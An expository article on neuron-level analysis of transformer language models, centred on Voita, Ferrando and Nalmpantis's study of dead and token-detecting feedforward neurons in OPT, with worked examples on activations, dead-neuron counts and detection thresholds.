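# Neuron-level analysis of language models after Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis

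## What a feedforward neuron does and what the 2023 study asked

Neuron-level analysis studies what each hidden unit in a language model contributes to the model's predictions. A small model has tens of thousands of these units and a large one has millions. Training sets their weights, and researchers find out only afterwards what a given unit responds to, if anything. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) surveyed the units of Meta's OPT family of models, working mostly from a record of which units were on and which were off. Their method is simple, but understanding it requires some knowledge of how a model turns text into a prediction.

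### From tokens to next-token scores

Transformers such as OPT predict text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. In the OPT vocabulary, the space before a word is part of the token, so "school" after a space, "school" without one, and "School" are three different tokens. This matters when counting the tokens a neuron responds to.

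The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers learned in training ($d$ is 768 in the smallest OPT model). OPT models also add a vector that depends only on the token's position in the text. The result passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by a feedforward block. Each block computes an output from the vector and adds it to the vector, so the vector at any depth equals the initial vector plus the outputs of all the blocks before it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers affect one another.

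Each token position has its own stream, and only attention carries information between positions. At each position, an attention block takes weighted mixes of the vectors at that position and earlier ones, transforms them and adds the result to the stream. A feedforward block works on each position separately, so if one of its neurons responds to a two-word phrase, an earlier attention block must already have brought information about the first word to the position of the second.

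After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream vector by the output matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the vector with a token's column is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives a probability for every possible next token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that, because the last vector is a sum and matrix multiplication distributes over sums, each token's score is also a sum, with separate terms for the embedding and for each attention and feedforward block. However, models normalise the stream (roughly, recentre it and rescale it to a standard length) before using it, so the score splits this way only if one treats the rescaling factor as a constant.

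### The feedforward block as a sum over neurons

A feedforward block consists of two matrices with a simple function between them. The first matrix turns the stream vector into a list of numbers that is typically four times as long. The function acts on each number separately. The second matrix turns the list back into a vector of length $d$, which the block adds to the stream. The units of the middle list are the feedforward neurons. With $4d$ neurons, each matrix has $4d^2$ entries, so the block has $8d^2$ parameters per layer, compared with $4d^2$ for attention. Most of a transformer's parameters are therefore the weights of these neurons.

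It helps to cut both matrices up by neuron. Neuron $i$ has one column of the first matrix, its input weights $w^{\text{in}}_i$, and one row of the second, its output weights $w^{\text{out}}_i$. Let $x$ be the normalised stream vector at some position. In OPT the neuron's activation at that position is

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_i + b_i), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z),$$

where $b_i$ is a learned constant that shifts the threshold. Apart from another constant vector, the output of the whole block is

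$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i a_i\, w^{\text{out}}_i .$$

A neuron fires when its activation is above zero. It then multiplies its output weights by the activation and adds the result to the stream. If it doesn't fire, it adds nothing. The input weights determine whether and how strongly the neuron fires, and the output weights determine the direction of what it adds. In a ReLU model, the activation can scale that addition but never reverse its direction. Researchers often say that a neuron "reads" from the stream, meaning the dot product with its input weights, and "writes" to it, meaning the addition.

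In a small example, the stream has two dimensions, the block has two neurons, and the vocabulary has two tokens, "tea" and "milk", whose columns in the output matrix are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The example omits the constants and the normalisation. The stream vector is $x = (3, 1)$, so before the block the scores are 4 for "tea" and 2 for "milk".

- Neuron A has input weights $(1, -1)$ and output weights $(0, -1)$. Its dot product with $x$ is 2, so its activation is 2 and it adds $(0, -2)$.
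- Neuron B has input weights $(-1, 2)$ and output weights $(3, 1)$. Its dot product is $-1$, which ReLU turns into 0, so it adds nothing.

The stream is now $(3, -1)$ and the scores have swapped to 2 for "tea" and 4 for "milk". The probability of "tea" has dropped from 88% to 12%. Neuron A alone accounts for the change, and one can calculate its effect from its output weights without running the model again. Multiplying these weights by the two columns gives $-1$ for "tea" and $+1$ for "milk", and the activation doubles both. In real models, hundreds or thousands of neurons may fire at once, and later layers respond to what earlier ones have added.

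### Gated neurons

Most current models compute the activation differently. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tried replacing the single dot product with the product of two, one of which first goes through a nonlinear function. In his tests on a text-to-text model, this lowered the prediction error for the same model size and amount of computation. He had no explanation for the gain and credited it to "divine benevolence". According to *Prox* (2026), gated blocks of this kind have largely replaced the older designs, and SwiGLU is the most common version, used in Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral among others. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) also lists DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2.

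Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the SwiGLU form out for a single neuron. A gated neuron has two vectors on the input side, gate weights and linear input weights, and its activation is

$$a_i = \mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot w^{\text{gate}}_i)\,(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_i), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

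Google's Gemma models use GeGLU, which replaces Swish with a similar curve, GELU. The sum over neurons stays the same, but the meaning of an activation changes. To see how with the toy numbers, suppose one neuron has gate weights $(1, -1)$, linear input weights $(-1, 2)$ and output weights $(0, -1)$.

| Stream vector | Gate product | After Swish | Linear product | Activation | Added to the stream |
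|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 | (0, −0.73) |
| (3, 1) | 2 | 1.76 | −1 | −1.76 | (0, 1.76) |
| (1, 2) | −1 | −0.27 | 3 | −0.81 | (0, 0.81) |

On one input the neuron lowers the score of "tea" and raises that of "milk"; on the next it does the reverse, and more strongly. The last row has a negative gate product, for which ReLU would output zero but Swish gives a small negative value. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which these small negative values clearly matter, though researchers often treat Swish as if it were ReLU.

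They also point out that flipping the signs of both a gated neuron's linear input weights and its output weights reverses the sign of its activation but leaves its output unchanged. The sign of the activation therefore can't be interpreted without looking at the output weights. And since a Swish activation is almost never exactly zero, anyone who wants to count how often neurons fire in Llama first has to choose a threshold for what counts as firing.

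### Why neurons and not coordinates of the stream

One could ask the same questions about the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. The usual reason for preferring feedforward neurons is that the stream can be rotated without changing the function the model computes. Everything that enters or leaves the stream goes through a matrix, and adjusting those matrices can compensate for the rotation. The numbers in every coordinate would then be entirely different, so nothing in the design makes coordinate 17 more meaningful than any other direction. Elhage and colleagues say that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning no preferred set of axes.

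The same trick fails in the middle of a feedforward block, because ReLU acts on each number separately. In the ReLU example above, the two dot products were $(2, -1)$, and ReLU turned them into $(2, 0)$. If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes roughly $(2.12, 0.71)$. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives $(2, -1)$. Neuron B now has an activation of $-1$ instead of $0$, and the block adds $(-3, -3)$ instead of $(0, -2)$. Changing the axes of this space therefore changes the model. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that single neurons are more likely than arbitrary directions to be meaningful on their own. A neuron can still be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

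The axes of real residual streams are also less arbitrary than the theory predicts. In large models, a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause by training models with a random rotation wherever a block reads from or writes to the stream. These models performed as well as ordinary ones, and the oversized coordinates disappeared from the stream. The researchers tentatively attribute the oversized coordinates to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales updates separately for each weight and so favours whatever axes the weights use. If so, they are a by-product of training that the model can do without, and the case for analysing neurons still stands.

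More direct evidence came later, from a gated model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many units of Llama 3.1 8B suffice to make a verb agree with its subject ("The parents" calls for "are", "The parent" for "is"). They left a chosen set of units active, held the rest at their average values, and checked whether the model still gave the correct verb a higher probability. A sufficient set of neuron activations could be about 100 times smaller than a sufficient set of coordinates from the blocks' outputs. They hypothesize that the element-wise nonlinearity explains this difference.

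### The study and the OPT models

Voita and Nalmpantis worked at Meta AI, where Ferrando, of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona, took part in the study as an intern. They posted it as a preprint in September 2023, and the conference version appeared in August 2024 in the Findings of ACL, a volume of the main computational linguistics conference (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024). Part of the aim was practical. As models grow, fewer researchers have the hardware to study their internals, so the three used only analyses that one graphics processor (GPU) can handle, even for a model too big to fit on it.

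The OPT models suited the neuron study. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta built the series to match the sizes and roughly the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3, and trained it on about 180 billion tokens of mostly English text, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. Meta published the weights of every model up to 66 billion parameters. The 175-billion-parameter model was available only on request, and the neuron study leaves it out. The neuron counts below follow from the usual four neurons per dimension of the residual stream.

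| Model | Layers | Stream dimensions | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| 350M | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| 1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 196,608 |
| 2.7B | 32 | 2,560 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
| 6.7B | 32 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 524,288 |
| 13B | 40 | 5,120 | 20,480 | 819,200 |
| 30B | 48 | 7,168 | 28,672 | 1,376,256 |
| 66B | 64 | 9,216 | 36,864 | 2,359,296 |

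A single layer of the 66B model has as many neurons as the whole 125M model. The models share a design and a body of training text, so comparing them shows how neurons change with scale. The 350M model is an exception because it normalises after each block, where the others normalise before, and several of the findings do not hold for it. OPT also uses ReLU, so researchers can tell whether a neuron is on or off without choosing a threshold. Relying on ReLU is also the study's main limitation. Voita and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other architectures and activation functions, and the gated models that have since become standard use a different activation function from OPT.

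The study asked when each neuron fires and what it then writes to the residual stream. Many neurons in the first half of the network are dead, which means they never fire on a large and varied body of text. In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% are dead. Many of the live neurons in that half are detectors that fire only on a few particular tokens or short word sequences. Most of the token detectors make the model less likely to predict the tokens that trigger them. Other neurons fire depending on a token's position in the text, and which token it is matters little or not at all.

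When the study appeared, researchers commonly viewed feedforward layers as key-value memories. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) had set out this view, in which a neuron's input weights (the key) match a pattern in the text and its output weights (the value) favour the tokens likely to come next. Voita and colleagues found neurons that fit this description, but argued that positional neurons do not, because they fire according to position regardless of the text and their output weights do not seem to favour any meaningful set of tokens.

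## Recording activations and counting the neurons that never fire

All the counts in the OPT study come from recording, for each neuron and each token of a large body of text, whether the activation was above zero. Voita and colleagues used only forward passes, in which each layer computes its output and the weights stay as Meta published them. This avoids most of the memory use of training, which also needs gradients and several extra numbers for every weight.

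### The recording step

At two bytes per parameter, the 66B model still needs about 132 GB, which is more than most single GPUs can hold. Each of its 64 layers has only about $12 \times 9{,}216^2 \approx 1.02$ billion parameters, or 2 GB, so the researchers kept the model in the computer's main memory and moved one layer at a time to the GPU. Recording activations this way for a batch of texts works as follows.

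1. Look up the embedding of every token and add the position vectors. This gives one stream vector per position.
2. Load the first layer, run its attention block, and run the feedforward block as far as the activations.
3. Note for every neuron the positions at which its activation is above zero.
4. Finish the layer, keep the new stream vectors, load the next layer in its place and repeat.

Anyone studying only the early layers can stop the forward pass there. Storage is also manageable if one keeps only the data needed for the analysis. A full on/off record of the 66B model over 20 million tokens would have 47 trillion entries and take up about 6 TB at one bit each. Finding dead neurons requires only one counter per neuron, or 2.4 million numbers.

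For most tests, the researchers used over 5 million tokens from Wikipedia, DM Mathematics (generated maths problems), the forums Hacker News and Reddit, and Codeparrot (program code). Much of this was held-out text from the same datasets that OPT had trained on. To count dead neurons, which never fire, they used more than 20 million tokens, taking more of the Wikipedia, maths and code text and adding European Parliament proceedings, legal texts, abstracts of medical papers, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange.

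The variety of text matters as much as the amount, because a neuron that responds to Python indentation will look dead on any number of court rulings. Inactivity on a single text is weak evidence that a neuron is dead. *Sharing Matters* (2024) reports that, on a test of factual knowledge, fewer than 10% of the neurons that were inactive on an example stayed inactive across all the examples.

The way the text is split, and which positions are kept, can also change the count of dead neurons. Voita and colleagues noticed neurons that fire only at the first few positions of a text. In sequences of 2,048 tokens, a neuron that fires only at the first position has a firing rate of about one in 2,000 and counts as alive. Researchers sometimes discard the first position because activations there are unusual, and the same neuron then counts as dead.

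### Dead neurons in the OPT models

A neuron's firing frequency is the number of tokens on which it fired divided by the number of tokens in the text, so a dead neuron has a frequency of zero. In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of the neurons are dead, which is over 25,800 neurons in each of those layers. All the layers with a substantial share of dead neurons are in the first half of the network. The researchers describe the second half as "fully 'alive'".

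Larger models have more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons fire less often. Within a model, the layers with the most dead neurons are also the ones where the remaining neurons fire least often.

This result is different from the more common finding that most neurons in a ReLU model are at zero on any given token. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons. If each fires on 5% of tokens, 95% of activations are zero and no neuron is dead. If five neurons fire on every token and the rest never fire, 95% of activations are again zero, but 95 neurons are dead. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BitSparse*, measured about 93% zeros in the feedforward layers of Nemotron-H, a recent Nvidia model that uses the square of ReLU. Nemotron-H could therefore have no dead neurons or a great many. Squaring leaves zeros at zero, so one could repeat the OPT count on Nemotron-H without choosing a threshold.

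### Dead or merely rare

Twenty million tokens sounds like a lot, but it is a small sample for a claim about "never". Suppose a neuron fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next. The chance that it stays silent for $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN},$$

which drops below 5% once $pN$ exceeds $\ln 20 \approx 3$. For $N$ = 20 million, that happens at $p \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-7}$, or one token in 6.7 million. So with 95% confidence, silence on 20 million tokens rules out only rates higher than this. A neuron that fires on average once in 20 million tokens has a 37% chance of passing for dead, and one that fires once in 100 million has an 82% chance.

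A neuron that fires once in 6.7 million tokens would still fire about 27,000 times over OPT's 180 billion training tokens. It could well have learned something useful that a sample of 20 million tokens does not contain.

The independence assumption also makes the test look more sensitive than it is. A neuron for chess openings might fire twenty times in one article and then stay silent for thousands of articles, so the number of separate texts matters more than the number of tokens. Twenty million tokens make about 9,800 stretches of 2,048 tokens each. The same calculation then rules out only neurons that fire in more than one stretch in 3,300. A neuron that fires twenty times in each such stretch could have an overall rate of one token in 330,000 and still go undetected.

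However, few of the silent neurons are likely to be close to these limits. If neurons each fired independently on an average of one token in 6.7 million, only 5% of them would stay silent. A layer would need more than 500,000 such neurons to leave 25,800 silent, but it has only 36,864. Most of the silent neurons must therefore fire much more rarely than the limit, fire mostly in a few kinds of text, or be dead.

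In principle, we could tell from the weights alone that some neurons never fire. Normalisation fixes the length of the stream vector before each neuron's learned scaling and shift, so $x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_i + b_i$ has a maximum. If that maximum is negative, neuron $i$ can't fire on any text. A neuron with a positive maximum may still be dead on all real text, because most vectors of the right length never occur in practice.

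Later studies counted dead neurons over far fewer tokens. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, followed small models through training and checked which neurons fired within one batch of 8,192 tokens. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, called a neuron dead if it did not fire during one training step, about a million tokens. Their models had an added penalty that pushes activations towards zero. The third column of the table shows the result of the calculation above for each definition.

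| Study | Silence that counts as death | Firing rates this rules out (95%, independent tokens) | Share dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | over 20 million tokens | above 1 in 6.7 million | over 70% in some layers of OPT 66B |
| Cetin and colleagues | 1,048,576 tokens | above 1 in 350,000 | over 30% on average across layers, with the penalty |
| Wild and Anderson | 8,192 tokens | above 1 in 2,700 | 87% in the first layer, 4% in the last |

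A neuron that responds to one moderately rare word could be counted as dead in the last row and alive in the first, so the percentages in the right-hand column are not comparable with one another.

Voita and colleagues acknowledge that the silent neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their text. They argue that this would only support their view that the model's early layers reserve particular neurons for particular patterns. This is a good argument for neurons that fire rarely, but it doesn't apply to neurons that can never fire. Those neurons have no pattern to respond to, and why training left them unused still needs an explanation.

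### Why some neurons stay silent

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis explain the dead neurons by the ratio of concepts to neurons. Early layers mostly handle shallow, discrete patterns such as particular words. These patterns are few enough that one could in principle list them, so a model with plenty of neurons can dedicate some to single patterns, and having more neurons makes this easier. Later layers handle fine shades of meaning, which far outnumber the neurons, so few neurons there can specialise. This explanation accounts for where the dead neurons are, why they increase with scale, and why token detectors were found in the same layers.

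Some evidence doesn't fit the idea that the model has surplus neurons. Ferrando and colleagues discuss the dead neurons alongside the finding that most early-layer neurons fire on many different word sequences. If neurons were in surplus, there would be no need for one neuron to respond to many patterns, yet this happens in layers where thousands of neurons never fire.

The 350M model has no dead neurons, and its neurons are less selective than the living neurons of the other OPT models. Its layers are wider than those of the 125M model and narrower than those of the 1.3B model, and all three were trained on the same text. An explanation based only on the number of patterns and the number of neurons would therefore predict a level of dead neurons between those of the 125M and 1.3B models.

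Voita and colleagues suggest that OPT-350M may differ because it unusually places normalisation after each block. They conclude that seemingly minor details can strongly affect how interpretable a model's parts are. The cause remains a guess, since they have only one such model and nobody retrained it with the normalisation moved. Still, the exception is reason enough not to expect OPT's percentages in a model of a different design.

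#### What happens during training

The usual explanation for dead ReLU neurons is based on gradients rather than concepts. If $x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_i + b_i$ is negative on every token, ReLU always outputs zero, and a small change to the neuron's weights doesn't change the output. The neuron therefore gets no gradient, and training can't revive it. On this account, an unusual batch of text occasionally produces a large update that pushes a neuron below its threshold, and it stays there.

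Wild and Anderson tested this by tracking neurons that stopped firing during training. Their main model had six layers of 32,768 neurons each and was trained for a million steps to predict the next token of web text. The table gives percentages of each layer's neurons.

| Layer | Firing in the first batch | Off by the end | Newly on by the end | Firing in a batch at the end | Firing on an average token at the end |
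|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0 | 83.8 | 0.05 | 13.3 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 93.2 | 15.6 | 1.7 | 79.3 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 90.9 | 22.5 | 2.6 | 71.0 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 89.0 | 20.2 | 4.3 | 73.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 88.2 | 10.6 | 8.5 | 86.1 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 87.5 | 3.8 | 12.2 | 95.6 | 3.0 |

About 5% of a layer's neurons were silent from initialization through the end of training, and unlucky random starting weights are enough to explain this. Most of the other silent neurons stopped firing during training, including nearly all of those in the first layer. Some neurons that were silent at first began firing later, especially in the last layer. A silent neuron's own weights receive no gradient, but the layers below it keep changing, which can shift its input until it fires.

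The timing is evidence against a series of accidents. Very few neurons died in the first 8,000 steps, then a great many did, and the number of dead neurons had largely settled by step 50,000. Wild and Anderson add that the learning rate peaked during those first 8,000 steps, when accidents should be most common. This point is weaker if the learning rate declined over the whole million steps, as is usual with their schedule, because it would still have been within 1% of its peak at step 50,000. The timing still counts against accidents because the death rate changed abruptly while the learning rate hardly changed.

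They then checked whether the silent neurons mattered. At step 50,000, they took one batch and forced the neurons that didn't fire in it (about 30% of the total) to zero for the remaining 95% of training. The model ended up as accurate as one trained without this change. When they switched off the same number of neurons at random, performance collapsed. So by this stage of training, even a sample as small as 8,192 tokens was enough to identify neurons that the model could do without.

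Another experiment tests the idea that a layer has more neurons than patterns. Wild and Anderson counted how many neurons each layer used at the end of training, then trained a new model with exactly that many per layer. This reduced the first layer from 32,768 neurons to 7,455. If the layer needed 7,455 neurons, the new model should have used all of them, but it used 1,364, or 18%, compared with 23% in the original run. The other layers also used about the same fraction as before, and the narrower model performed substantially worse.

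The dead neurons were thus unnecessary after 50,000 steps, but apparently not at the beginning. Wild and Anderson suggest that only a certain fraction of random starting weights suits the features a layer tends to learn. A wide layer would then do better because it starts with more candidates, and the unsuitable ones stop firing.

The learning rate matters too. With peak rates of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, the first layer ended up using 37%, 25% and 13% of its neurons. The text and the width were the same each time, so the number of patterns can't explain a threefold difference. (At 0.005 the figure rose again, to 20%.)

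In OPT, living neurons fire least often in the layers with the most dead neurons, but these small models show the opposite pattern. In Wild and Anderson's first layer, 13.3% of neurons fire in a batch and 4.1% on an average token, so a surviving neuron fires on about 31% of tokens. In the last layer, where almost all neurons survive, they fire on 3% of tokens. The models differ in so many ways that it's hard to say why OPT looks different, but a high share of dead neurons in a layer is, on its own, poor evidence that the surviving ones are specialized detectors.

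#### Penalties and optimizers

Cetin and colleagues, from Sakana AI and Nvidia, wanted models with as few non-zero activations as possible, because such models can run faster. They used gated neurons with ReLU on the gate, which gives exact zeros. They also added an L1 penalty, proportional to the average absolute activation, to the ordinary training loss. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty strength they recommend cut the average number of neurons firing per token from 911 to 29 out of 5,632, with almost no loss of accuracy. More than 30% of neurons were already dead after about 1,000 of the 30,000 training steps, and stronger penalties left more neurons dead.

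Two changes to training prevented nearly all of these deaths. The first left the penalty out for the first 5,000 steps and then phased it in, but many more neurons then fired per token. The second replaced a tenth of every gate weight in each dead neuron with random noise after each step. Models trained the second way still had only 29 neurons firing per token. Their average score on seven benchmarks rose from 46.2% to 46.6%, and their prediction loss stayed the same. Small weight changes were enough to get the neurons firing again, so they had not died for lack of anything useful to compute, but reviving them barely improved the models.

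The training algorithm can also kill neurons. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, studied Muon, an alternative to Adam that several developers now use for large models. Muon replaces each weight update with a nearby matrix whose columns have length one and are at right angles. The input side of a feedforward block has more rows (neurons) than columns (stream dimensions), and for such a tall matrix this condition can leave some rows with almost nothing. With three neurons and two dimensions, the update

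$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

meets the condition perfectly and leaves the third neuron unchanged. A neuron with small updates learns little, so it contributes little and continues to get small updates. Dewulf and colleagues call a neuron dead when both its gradient signal and its updates stay small, which is a different definition again from silence on a body of text.

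In publicly available models trained with Muon, they found dead neurons mainly in the early layers, as in OPT. OPT predates Muon, so Muon can't be the cause there, but the similarity shows that shallow patterns aren't needed to explain why dead neurons concentrate in early layers. Their algorithm, Aurora, evens out the updates and prevented neuron death in all their experiments. A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained with Aurora scored 9.1 points higher than a Muon-trained one on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Aurora also changes the updates of living neurons, so preventing neuron death may not account for the whole gain.

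Dead neurons can also be concentrated in a network's late layers. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) studies image models and defines a neuron as dead if its maximum activation on the test images is below 0.01. In ViT-L/16, an image transformer, every neuron in the last block was dead, although under the concept-to-neuron account dead neurons should be least likely there.

Together, these experiments narrow what the explanation by Voita and colleagues can account for. A limited stock of shallow patterns may well be why so many living neurons in OPT's early layers are specialised, but the number of neurons that die seems to depend heavily on the model's design and the details of training. No one has run the experiments on OPT itself that would separate the causes.

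### When no activation is exactly zero

In models with GELU or Swish, any count of active neurons depends on a threshold. Without one, nearly every neuron counts as active. In the comparison by Cetin and colleagues, all 5,632 neurons of a layer were non-zero on every token in the version with a Swish gate.

The simplest choice is to keep zero as the threshold. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) did this in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, as part of a comparison of neurons with sparse autoencoders. They called a neuron alive if its activation was above zero at least once in 4 million tokens of web text. 99.9% of neurons were alive in the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and the rate rounded to 100% in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

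A gated neuron almost always passes this test, so these rates are weak evidence against the OPT results. Its activation is the product of two factors and is positive whenever they have the same sign. If a neuron's gate product is $-5$ on every token, it would be dead with a ReLU gate, but Swish turns $-5$ into about $-0.03$. If the linear product is then $-1$ on even one token, the activation is about $+0.03$ and the neuron counts as alive. Models with random weights, which Ye and colleagues included as a baseline, also scored 100%, so the test provides little evidence about whether training has put the neurons to use.

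The choice of layer also matters, because both headline figures come from halfway up the network and OPT's dead neurons are in earlier layers.

In a stricter version of the test, Ye and colleagues kept only the ten activations with the largest absolute values on each token and set the rest to zero. Even so, 98.4% of the neurons in the Gemma layer and 99.2% of those in the Llama layer had a positive activation among the ten at least once. These neurons clearly produce more than the small values that leak through a closed gate, so the middle layers of these models seem to be fully in use. The layers of OPT from the middle upwards also seem to be fully in use.

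For GELU models without a gate, the sign test works much as it does for OPT, because GELU is positive exactly when its input is. Ye and colleagues ran it on several sizes of Pythia, which is this type of model, and got 100% every time. This comparison is fairer, and it suggests that Pythia may really have fewer dead neurons than OPT. But they give one figure per model size rather than per layer, so the results don't show what happens in the first few layers.

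#### Thresholds based on what a neuron adds

A different approach is to ignore the sign and look at the size of a neuron's contribution. In *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) proposed to treat a neuron as active if the vector it adds to the stream is longer than some threshold $\epsilon$. This takes the output weights into account: a large activation with tiny output weights changes little. To choose $\epsilon$, they measure how much of the block's output would go missing without the inactive neurons. If $n_i = a_i\, w^{\text{out}}_i$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ and $D$ is the set of neurons with contributions shorter than $\epsilon$, the error is

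$$\mathrm{CETT} = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_{i \in D} n_i \right\rVert}{\left\lVert \mathrm{FFN}(x) \right\rVert},$$

where the bars stand for the length of a vector and CETT for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". Suppose four neurons contribute $(3, 0)$, $(0, 4)$, $(0.3, 0.4)$ and $(0.3, -0.4)$, and $\epsilon$ is 1. The last two have length 0.5 and fall below the threshold. Their sum is $(0.6, 0)$, the whole output is $(3.6, 4)$ with length 5.4, and so the error is 0.11. Half the neurons count as inactive, and because their contributions partly cancel, dropping both costs less than their separate lengths suggest.

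Contributions get longer in later layers, so the researchers fix the acceptable error and set $\epsilon$ separately for each layer. In Llama 2 7B, they could skip about 70% of neurons on each token at an error of 0.2, and the average score on a set of standard benchmarks fell by about one point. Skipping 95% lowered the score by over five points. The model therefore relies on a minority of its neurons for any one token, even though every activation is non-zero.

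Luo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsing Law*, compared the CETT rule with three others: skipping only exact zeros, using one fixed cut-off for all layers, and keeping a fixed number of active neurons per layer. For the same number of skipped neurons, the CETT rule damaged predictions least. They set its threshold by raising it until the model's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, was 1% higher than with all neurons. By this standard, one of their ReLU models had 61% fewer active neurons than a count of non-zero activations gives, so most of the neurons that fired could be skipped with little effect on predictions.

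Luo and colleagues also found that the activation function decides how sparsity changes over training. If $A$ is the share of neurons active per token and $D$ is now the amount of training data, their models follow

$$A_{\text{ReLU}}(D) = e^{-cD^{\alpha} + b} + A_0, \qquad A_{\text{Swish}}(D) = A_0 - \frac{c}{D^{\alpha}},$$

with separately fitted constants in each case. With more data, ReLU models become sparser and Swish models less sparse, each approaching its own limit $A_0$. OPT's firing frequencies are therefore partly a product of how long Meta trained it.

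The limits hardly depended on model size between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters, as long as the ratio of width to depth stayed similar. In OPT, by contrast, living neurons fire less often in larger models. But the two groups measured different things. Luo and colleagues average over all neurons and layers and discount weak firing, while Voita and colleagues leave out dead neurons and count any activation above zero.

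Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, show how much the number of active neurons can depend on the definition of "active". They trained small networks with a single hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on artificial data, and counted a neuron as active if it belonged to the smallest set that carries 99.9% of the total importance for the output. By this measure, the ReLU network had 3,879 active neurons, the GELU network 431, one with a ReLU gate 406, and one with a Swish gate 249. Counting non-zero activations instead would make nearly all 4,096 neurons of the Swish-gated network active, so the definition alone changes its count by a factor of 16. The numbers from these toy networks don't carry over to language models.

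All the thresholds based on size classify neurons one token at a time, and many neurons below the threshold on one token will be above it on another. To find dead neurons in the OPT sense, one would have to record each neuron's largest contribution over millions of tokens and count how many neurons in each layer never reach the threshold. The alternative is to change the model. Wild and Anderson cite earlier work that switched GELU and Swish models to ReLU with little loss after a short period of further training. One can then record whether each neuron is on or off, but for a slightly different model from the one people use.

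## Finding neurons that detect tokens and word sequences

In the layers where OPT has most of its dead neurons, the other neurons fire rarely. To find out what activates them, Voita and colleagues first considered the simplest possibility, that a neuron fires on a few particular tokens regardless of the preceding text. Their record of firings on over 5 million tokens is enough to find such neurons, but the number found depends on how strictly they are defined.

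### The test for a token detector

The test has three steps, and every neuron goes through them separately.

1. Count the neuron's firings on each token and rank the tokens by that count. Starting from the top, find how many tokens it takes to cover 95% of all firings. Keep the neuron if the answer is between one and five.
2. For each token, divide the neuron's firings by the number of times the token occurs. Keep the tokens on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the time.
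3. Add up the firings on the tokens kept in step 2. If they make up at least 95% of all the neuron's firings, it is a token detector.

Step 2 matters because a neuron can fire on only one token and still miss many of that token's occurrences. For example, a neuron that fires only on " bank", and only in texts about money, might miss two thirds of the token's occurrences. Such a neuron responds to the token in a particular context, so it isn't a token detector.

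Take an invented neuron with 10,000 firings.

| Token | Occurrences | Firings | Share of occurrences | Share of all firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " title" | 6,000 | 5,900 | 98% | 59% |
| "title" | 2,500 | 2,450 | 98% | 24.5% |
| "Title" | 1,300 | 1,250 | 96% | 12.5% |
| " entitled" | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 4% |

The top three tokens cover 9,600 firings, so the neuron passes step 1. Step 2 removes " entitled". The three remaining tokens account for 96% of the firings, and the neuron passes.

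Now suppose it fires on only 94% of the occurrences of " title", or 5,640 of them, and nothing else changes. It has 9,740 firings in all, and the same three tokens still cover 96% of them. But " title" drops out at step 2, and the other two tokens account for only 3,700 firings, or 38%, so the neuron fails. It would pass with cut-offs of 94%, but with cut-offs of 97% even the original neuron would fail, because it fires on slightly too few occurrences of "Title". The number of detectors found therefore depends on the cut-offs, and Voita and colleagues report it for only one setting.

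Whether a neuron passes also depends on the mix of texts. In a collection with more court rulings, " entitled" might occur 10,000 times instead of 1,000. If the original neuron still fired on 40% of those occurrences, the title tokens would make up only 71% of its firings, and it would fail even though its weights hadn't changed.

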